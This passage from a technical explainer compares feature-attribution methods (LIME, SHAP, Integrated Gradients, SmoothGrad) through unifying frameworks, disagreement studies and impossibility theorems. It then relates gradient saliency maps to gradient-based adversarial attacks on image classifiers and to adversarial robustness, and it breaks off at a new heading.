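- Shapley value: if $a$ appears first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it appears second, it adds nothing. The average is 0.5.

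The methods measure different things, so none of these answers is a mistake. The agreement at 0.5 is partly coincidence, though. At the input (2, 1), the sum along the path is $3\alpha$, so the function levels off a third of the way along. Integrated Gradients then gives $2 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.67$ to $a$ and 0.33 to $b$. LIME and the Shapley value still give 0.5 to each, because they use only the four masked copies, whose outputs are the same as before.

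LIME's answer also depends on its bandwidth. At the default of 0.25, the copy with both features hidden has a weight of $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$. The model outputs 1 for the other three copies, so the regression fits an almost flat surface, and the coefficient of $a$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.001 (ignoring the ridge penalty). In this two-feature example, changing the bandwidth alone moves LIME from the methods that credit $a$ to those that do not.

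### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model near the input. The methods differ in which altered copies they use and in how they measure the fit. In symbols, each method solves

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is a random change to it, and $g$ is a linear function. The distribution of $\xi$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from the model $f$ on an altered copy, and it has to be zero on the whole neighbourhood exactly when the two functions agree there.

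Surrogate methods use the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$. To bring in gradient methods, Han and colleagues use the squared difference between their gradients, which ignores any constant gap between the two functions. The gradient of $g(x) = w^\top x$ is $w$ everywhere, so with $n$ noisy copies the problem becomes

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla f(x_0 + \xi_k) - w\big\|^2$$

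The vector with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of vectors is their average. The solution is therefore the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the raw gradient.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero uses copies $\xi x_0$, in which the same random number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 scales every feature. The loss compares rates of change as $\xi$ varies. By the chain rule, each derivative includes the feature's value as a factor, so the $w$ that minimizes the loss is the average gradient multiplied by the input. If $\xi$ stays very close to 1, the result is gradient times input.

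The table lists all eight methods. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of masking features, and occlusion removes one feature at a time.

| Method | Altered copies | What the linear function matches | Score if the model is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients | Weight |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients | Weight |
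| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs | Weight |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients | Weight × input |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | Weight × input |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs | Weight × input |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs | Weight × input |
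| Occlusion | One feature masked at a time | Drop in output | Weight × input |

The disagreement in the last column does not come from non-linearity. Suppose the model is $3a + 0.1b$ and the input is $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$. The weights are 3 and 0.1, so $a$ ranks first. The weights times the inputs are 0.3 and 1, so $b$ ranks first. The weights measure sensitivity, while the products measure the effect of removing each input by setting it to zero. Both the gradient and surrogate families include methods of each type, so this difference does not match the usual division between them.

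Han and colleagues found the same split in a small neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 statistics. Over 100 test inputs, raw gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also gave explanations that resembled one another, but not those from the first two methods.

For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the methods that return weights, because they think a good explanation of a linear model should recover that model. This criterion favours asking how the output changes with a feature over asking how much the feature contributed. A feature's contribution to a linear model's output is its weight times its input value, and that answer is also faithful to the model. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss would make Integrated Gradients return weights.

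Their objection to masking is stronger. For the model $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or replaced with zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion only switch features on and off, so they all give this feature a score of 0, even though the output changes as soon as $x$ moves away from 1.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all possible inputs:

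$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

However well an explanation fits the model $f$ in one neighbourhood of an input $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood of $x_0$ where its worst-case loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any function in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The worst-case loss on that line is the explanation's worst loss anywhere, so it cannot be smaller than $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

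In the two-feature example, if both features range from 0 to 1 and the loss is the absolute error, the best linear function is $0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$. It is wrong by 0.25 at (0, 0), at (1, 1) and wherever the features sum to 1. Large-bandwidth LIME finds exactly this function, which has no large errors but is wrong at the input itself. The raw gradient corresponds to the constant function 1, which is exact near (1, 1) but wrong by 1 at the baseline.

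The theorem holds for any type of model, but this generality makes it weak. The second neighbourhood may have to extend very far from the input, so we cannot use the theorem to predict whether two methods with similar neighbourhoods will differ. It does show that looking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. Similarly, the type of perturbation used in a faithfulness test determines which method scores best.

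### Methods that do not fit the framework

Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM are not linear approximations in this sense. Most of them change the rules of the backward pass, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different explanations if their layers differ, whereas an approximation of the function would give both networks the same explanation.

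Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM from their framework because it relies on gradients of class scores, which Srinivas and Fleuret showed can change without affecting the network's decisions. The same reasoning applies to raw gradients of class scores, which the framework includes. A better reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that it reads the activations of one inner layer, so its map depends on both the function the network computes and the steps it uses to compute it.

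Maps that show only the gradient's magnitude don't fit the framework either, because a linear function with only positive weights cannot match a model with negative weights. This excludes Simonyan and colleagues' original maps, but not the signed derivatives used to compute them.

Sarpong and Commey use a broader scheme with five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the *conservation rule*, which governs the quantity a method passes back through the layers. Including the conservation rule allows the scheme to cover relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Their survey also lists cases where these methods match simpler ones. For instance, one version of relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. A method that generally falls outside Han and colleagues' framework can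 therefore give the same scores as a method inside it for a particular network.

### When SmoothGrad and LIME are the same

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, while C-LIME fits a regression to the network's outputs on such copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods return the same explanation when both use enough copies drawn from the same Gaussian distribution around the input.

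The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Let $u$ be a noisy copy of the input $x$, with variance $\sigma^2$. C-LIME fits a straight line to the outputs by ordinary least squares, without distance weights or a penalty. The slope of such a line is the covariance divided by the variance:

$$w_{\text{C-LIME}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, f(u))}{\sigma^2}$$

SmoothGrad computes the average derivative. If $p$ is the Gaussian density, then $p'(u) = -\frac{u - x}{\sigma^2}\,p(u)$, and integration by parts gives

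$$\mathbb{E}[f'(u)] = \int f'(u)\,p(u)\,du = -\int f(u)\,p'(u)\,du = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (u - x)\,f(u)\,p(u)\,du = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, f(u))}{\sigma^2}$$

This step is known as Stein's lemma. With many features and independent noise, the same calculation works for each feature. In the two-feature example, C-LIME with a noise level of 0.5 would therefore give each feature 0.08, the same as SmoothGrad does.

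Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but their proof uses integration by parts, which requires a function without jumps. ReLU networks meet this requirement because their outputs are continuous. A decision tree's output jumps between constant values, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME fits a line across the jumps and returns a nonzero slope.

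The two methods need very different numbers of samples. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the limit with probability $1 - \delta$ for an input with $d$ features, the bounds are

$$n_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \ge C\left(\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\ln\frac{d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{C-LIME}} \ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\ \varepsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\big)^{2}}$$

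where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the gradient and $C$ is a constant that need not be the same in both. SmoothGrad's requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's has an extra factor of $d$. This makes sense, because one backward pass yields a derivative for every feature and one query yields a single number. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, an unpenalised regression has no unique solution until it has at least 150,529 copies. SmoothGrad typically uses about 50.

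In practice, far fewer samples than the bounds require can be enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks trained on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, and the explanations nearly matched after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad converged faster. Smaller noise also sped up convergence, although the bound for C-LIME increases as the noise approaches zero. They attribute this mismatch to their proof's worst-case analysis. They also use the shared limit to prove a stability theorem for both methods.

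The result shows that derivatives and queries lead to the same explanation when the neighbourhood is the same, so the choice between them does not in itself make explanations differ. SmoothGrad is still not equivalent to the version of LIME that people run on photographs, which hides whole superpixels.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients on real images

The closest gradient-based relative of standard LIME is Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether their formula for LIME's coefficients on a linear model also works for neural networks if an average gradient replaces the weight:

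$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big((1-\alpha)\,\xi + \alpha\,\bar\xi\,\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\xi$ is the photograph and $\bar\xi$ is its mean-colour fill. The right-hand side is Integrated Gradients with $\bar\xi$ as the baseline, summed over the pixels $J_j$ of superpixel $j$.

They compared the five superpixels with the largest positive scores under each method, using 1,000 images for each network. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They repeated the comparison with the top ten.

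| Network | Images | Top-five overlap | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the two lists of five share between two and three superpixels. With about 60 superpixels per ImageNet photograph, two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05. The methods agree far more often than chance, even on a large network, but someone who saw only one list would miss about half of the other.

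Garreau and Mardaoui conclude that the link weakens as models become more complex. This is plausible, since Integrated Gradients uses only images on the line between the photograph and the filled version, while LIME uses images with a random half of the superpixels replaced. If the network is close to linear, this difference doesn't matter. But the drop from 0.71 to 0.43 coincides with a switch from tiny images to ordinary photographs, which changes the number and size of the superpixels. LIME's random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the mismatch too.

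The exact scores differed considerably even when the top superpixels matched. If only a rough list of important regions is needed, Integrated Gradients takes much less computing, with 20 gradient computations compared to LIME's 1,000 queries. However, Integrated Gradients only works for a network whose output changes smoothly.

### How often explanations disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagree. Most counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed. They did not care whether the scores matched, since a regression coefficient and a Shapley value are not directly comparable.

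The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *signed rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position and sign in both. They compared raw gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP.

On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, raw gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. Han and colleagues later derived this same divide, between weights and weights times inputs, so a large part of the disagreement among gradient methods comes from which quantity they compute. The rank correlation was negative on several inputs for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

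Agreement was worse on a network that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

For photographs, Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of an 18-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what unrelated maps would have.

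The comparison behind these figures is uneven, so they don't establish that surrogate methods are reliable and gradient methods are not. The surrogate methods ranked regions from ready-made segmentation maps, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Two pixel-level explanations can highlight the same object but rank its thousands of pixels differently. Integrated Gradients also multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline, which can reverse the sign. Krishna and colleagues accept that the level of detail may explain much of the contrast. They did not compare surrogate methods with gradient methods on photographs, so Garreau and Mardaoui's figures are more useful for that comparison.

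Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know how to choose. They chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, though nothing in the study suggests that it was right more often.

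### The same predictions from different networks

Maps can also differ because the networks differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* describes a 2026 study of networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The researchers kept the weights of six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict human ratings of 1,367 images. They repeated the training ten times per network with different random seeds and data splits, and produced maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks areas of several sizes.

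Several networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human ratings. The VGG networks did so mainly by tracking image quality. Among the other successful networks, each network's maps usually stayed similar across training runs, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well. The study therefore advises against treating such maps as evidence of what people look at.

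The maps can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, the earlier function, $f = \min(1, a + b)$ for non-negative inputs, and $h = \min(1, 2a)$ make identical predictions on every input that occurs. At (1, 1), the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ are correctly 0.5 and 0.5 for $f$, but 1 and 0 for $h$, which ignores $b$.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are *collinear*, meaning that they rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which was checked in Lean, assumes only that there are equally good models that use the features differently. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so networks can use them in many different ways and perform equally well.

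### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Suppose someone has an attribution map and wants to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot be relied on for this. The class consists of methods that satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness, where the baseline may be a whole set of inputs whose outputs are averaged.
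- Linearity, in a specific sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and ordinary LIME do not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not cover them.

The idea behind the proof is that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as $f(x) - f(x')$ for a single baseline $x'$, regardless of the slope at $x$. For example, one model is $f_1(x) = x$, and another, $f_2$, rises as $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so the feature gets a score of 1 in both. Yet increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of $f_1$ and lowers the output of $f_2$.

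The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour near the input. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of the two a model follows. Let the specificity be the probability of recognising the first pattern correctly, and the sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

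which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline places some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black baseline usually does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either pattern near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent such functions. If we knew that the model was linear, the theorem would not apply and the attribution would be informative.

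The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, does not guarantee that a method's scores predict the effects of small changes. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem concerns worst-case models, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing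 at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to.

All five methods were close to random guessing on images, though raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. But the image tests treated single pixels as features, and one pixel rarely has much effect on a classifier. The result is therefore a good reason not to trust an individual pixel's score, but weaker evidence about whether a superpixel's score is reliable. For a precisely defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and querying the model directly.

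### When a local explanation carries information

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that raw gradients can perfectly detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input. They state this for every function with a gradient at the input, which seems too broad. A function can be flat at that point and rise steeply right beside it, so no single neighbourhood size is small enough for all functions. Choosing a size requires knowing something about how quickly the gradient can change.

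Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make that condition explicit. They start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction $f(x_0)$ reduces this set, and learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may reduce it further:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

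To count as *informative*, an explanation must rule out some pattern of predictions, not just a few models. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some combination of outputs on the sample that was possible before.

Whether an explanation passes depends on what the user already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
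|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, any continuously differentiable function with a bounded gradient, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate, or a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The negative result for gradients follows from making a tiny dent in the function around $x_0$. The dent can produce any gradient at $x_0$ without changing the function's value at any sampled input. Even a function known to be almost linear can have such dents, so its gradient at a point may reveal nothing about its overall slope. Limiting how fast the gradient can change prevents this, because altering the gradient at $x_0$ then also changes the outputs in the region around it.

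In the version of SHAP that Günther and colleagues study, the scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$, even if those inputs are otherwise far from it. When features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share a value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore fit every sampled output by giving each sample its own tiny region, and still have any permitted SHAP values. The same thing happens when features always move together, as $a$ and $b$ did in the comparison of $f$ and $h$, because SHAP then depends on combinations that never occur in the data, where the model could give any output.

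An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input, so the positive results do not show that gradients are useful for any particular purpose. The negative results assume that the user knows only that the model belongs to a very large set, which is unrealistic for a trained network of known size.

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to later work. Their positive result on gradients requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit, because its gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. A network with smooth activations and bounded weights does have one, although it may be too loose to be very useful. They suggest supplying information about the model's stability along with the explanation, since a gradient known to stay nearly constant around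 the input restricts what the model can do there.

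## How gradient explanations relate to gradient-based adversarial attacks

A raw-gradient map shows where small changes to a photograph would change a class score the most. An attacker who wants to change the network's decision without visibly altering the photograph needs the same information and can get it from the same kind of backward pass.

### One set of derivatives

A saliency map usually starts from a class score, while an attack usually starts from the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. For a classifier, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$. Its gradient is a weighted sum of class-score gradients:

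$$J = -\log P_y, \qquad \nabla J = \sum_k \big(P_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\,\nabla S_k$$

For the earlier photograph with scores of 5 for Pomeranian, 4 for tennis ball and 0 for teapot, this gives

$$\nabla J = -0.273\,\nabla S_{\text{Pomeranian}} + 0.268\,\nabla S_{\text{ball}} + 0.005\,\nabla S_{\text{teapot}}$$

The attacker raises the loss by lowering the Pomeranian score and raising the tennis-ball score. The teapot score hardly matters because the network gives that class almost no probability.

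The connection is even closer if a map explains the probability instead of the class score. Since $\nabla P_y = -P_y \nabla J$, the map's magnitudes are those of the loss gradient multiplied by the constant $P_y$. Software that rescales every map to full brightness would display the same picture for both gradients.

The weights in the sum add up to zero, so anything added equally to every class score cancels out. The change Srinivas and Fleuret describe can therefore alter a network's class-score maps without affecting an attack on the loss.

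### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turn these derivatives into an attack. Suppose the attacker can change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$. If input $i$ changes by $\eta_i$, the loss rises by about $\sum_i \eta_i\,\partial J/\partial x_i$, which is the same kind of linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues use for their maps. Each term in the sum is largest when the input moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. The attacked image is therefore

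$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J)$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and it takes one backward pass. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read the digits. Attacks on photographs need much smaller changes. In an example with GoogLeNet, the attack changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

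A single step relies on the derivatives staying the same over its whole length. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla J(x_t)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. In the experiments, each step changed each value by one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took 20 steps for an $\varepsilon$ of 16. A variant lowers the loss for a wrong class that the attacker chooses, which can make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

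Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy with changes of 2 levels, but increasing the changes to as many as 32 levels made little further difference. The iterated attack fooled the network more often than the one-step attack as long as the changes stayed below 48 levels. One likely reason is that gradients differ between nearly identical images, as Smilkov and colleagues found, so the derivatives at the original photograph poorly predict how the network responds 30 levels away.

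### Many small changes add up

The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, while a typical saliency map uses only the magnitudes. A pixel with a derivative of 0.05 is 500 times as bright on the map as one with a derivative of 0.0001, but the attack changes both by the same amount. Neither the heatmap nor the attack's pattern of changes contains enough information to reconstruct the other.

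People also read the map by eye, so they notice a few bright areas and ignore a faint speckle over the rest. The attack gets its strength from the total. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear score, $w^\top x + b$. If every one of $n$ inputs moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

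where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. Take a photograph with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, and a mean absolute weight of 0.01. One grey level is 1/255, so changing every input by one level moves the score by

$$\frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

That is far more than the Pomeranian's lead of 1 over the tennis ball, and no person would see the difference in the image. The effect depends on the direction of each change. If all the weights have the same size and each input instead moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by only about 0.015.

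Now suppose the attacker can alter only 7,500 inputs, a square of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours. If the weights there are of average size, changing each input by one grey level moves the score by up to 0.29, so the same shift of 5.9 takes about 20 grey levels. Attacks confined to a region, like those Göpfert and colleagues used to test explanations, therefore tend to need larger changes to each pixel.

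Kurakin and colleagues note that an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. The same arithmetic helps explain why this happens even though the maps of different networks can look quite different. Suppose two linear scores have weights of equal size whose signs agree on 55% of the inputs. An attack designed for the first score moves the second 10% as much as the first, or 0.59 per grey level. That is nearly 40 times the effect of random changes, although a person comparing the two sets of signs would see almost no resemblance.

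Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after the attack. The attack's pattern is the sign of each weight, and they write that people would not readily recognise it as related to 3s and 7s. Even so, the pattern describes exactly how to change the classifier's decisions.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, and the study found that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that moving in the attack's direction crosses more region boundaries than moving in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the argument, in which the network is exactly linear between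 the two images. But the network's slope can change little overall across many regions, so a linear approximation can still predict the effect of an attack reasonably well.

### A wrong explanation, or a right one of a fragile network?

A raw-gradient map for a photo of a dog may look noisy because the explanation method is at fault, which is the usual motivation for smoothing. The map may also be correct, because the network really is sensitive to the carpet around the dog.

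Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, lean towards the second response. They point out that many attacks use these raw gradients, so a method that smooths them away may hide a real weakness. The need for smoothing may be a sign that something is wrong with the network. SmoothGrad, for example, gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network, but an attacker targets the original.

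Adversarial examples are good evidence that the sensitivity is real. If the derivatives over the carpet were meaningless, changing the carpet in the direction they indicate would not help to flip the decision. When the fast gradient sign method succeeds, it shows that the signs of the derivatives are right and that many small effects add up, but not that the brightest pixels in the map matter most. The method ignores magnitudes, so it would produce exactly the same image if someone shuffled them among the pixels and left the signs in place.

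Whether the map is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking why the network chose "Pomeranian" usually wants to know whether hiding part of the image would change the decision. Hiding the carpet may not change it, even if adding a carefully designed pattern to the carpet would. The rooster behind the yellow flowers is a similar case.

The two answers are compatible because a noisy map can correctly show what the network is sensitive to while poorly showing what evidence it used. Such a map is more useful to someone worried about attackers than to someone who wants to know what the network recognised.

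### Distance to the decision boundary

If noisy gradients reflect a fragile network, a more robust network should have clearer ones. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks the training images with the current network and then trains on the results:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

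Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its first-layer weights also became more localised and easier to interpret. Later studies found that the raw-gradient maps of robust networks often show recognisable parts of the photograph.

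Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometric explanation. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $\langle x, z\rangle$, the product of the image $x$ with a fixed weight vector $z$. A change $e$ flips the decision only if it moves this product past zero, so $|\langle e, z\rangle|$ must exceed $|\langle x, z\rangle|$. For a change of length $\|e\|$, the largest possible movement is $\|e\|\,\|z\|$, which happens when $e$ is parallel to $z$. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is therefore

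$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is now the angle between the image and $z$. But $z$ is also the gradient of the score. The distance to the boundary thus equals the *alignment* of the gradient with the image, $|\langle x, \nabla S\rangle| / \|\nabla S\|$. (Zheng and colleagues' alignment is also divided by the length of the image and keeps its sign.)

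For example, the two-pixel image (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the gradient points along (1, 0), the boundary is 3 away from the image. If it points along (3, 4), like the image, the boundary is 5 away, the maximum possible. If it points along (4, −3), at right angles to the image, the image lies on the boundary. A linear classifier can only become more robust at a given image if its gradient looks more like that image or its negative.

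Some deep networks follow the same rule. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every class score. Therefore $S(x) = \langle x, \nabla S(x)\rangle$, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to the class score. If we estimate the distance to the boundary by replacing the network with its linear approximation at $x$, the estimate again equals an alignment, now between $x$ and the gradient of the gap between the top class's score and its nearest rival's.

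Constant terms loosen the connection. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and let $\beta$ be the part of the gap that comes from constant terms. Etmann and colleagues show that the estimated distance satisfies

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

A network can therefore become more robust without its gradient looking more like the image, if the second term grows instead. In addition, an ordinary saliency map shows only the gradient of the top score, which may point in a different direction from $g$.

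To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven settings. They made networks harder to attack by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient, instead of using adversarial training, and varied the strength of the penalty. They then used three attacks to estimate how far 1,000 images per network were from the decision boundary.

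On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where constant terms started to make up a large part of the score gaps, which is consistent with the inequality.

The results for individual images were less consistent. On MNIST, images farther from the boundary had better-aligned gradients. On ImageNet, distance and alignment had no visible correlation within any single network, even though their medians rose together across networks. The product of the image and its normalised gradient was about as likely to be negative as positive, so the gradient resembled a photographic negative about as often as it resembled the photograph. Based on the theory, we can therefore expect a more robust ImageNet network to have clearer gradients on average, but we can't judge from a particular photograph's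 gradient map whether the network is robust on that photograph.

Etmann and colleagues also found that, on both datasets, the tangent estimate correlated closely with the distance found by a strong attack. This supports the view that a linear approximation helps predict attacks even if the network is not exactly linear, at least for networks trained with a gradient penalty.

Alignment is a limited measure of how clear a map is. On MNIST, the black background is zero, so it adds nothing to the product, even where the map correctly marks a missing stroke as important. Alignment also changes with how the software stores colours. More importantly, it does not measure faithfulness. Guided backpropagation produces maps that closely resemble the photograph but barely differ between classes.

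### Why attacks limited per pixel lead to sparse maps

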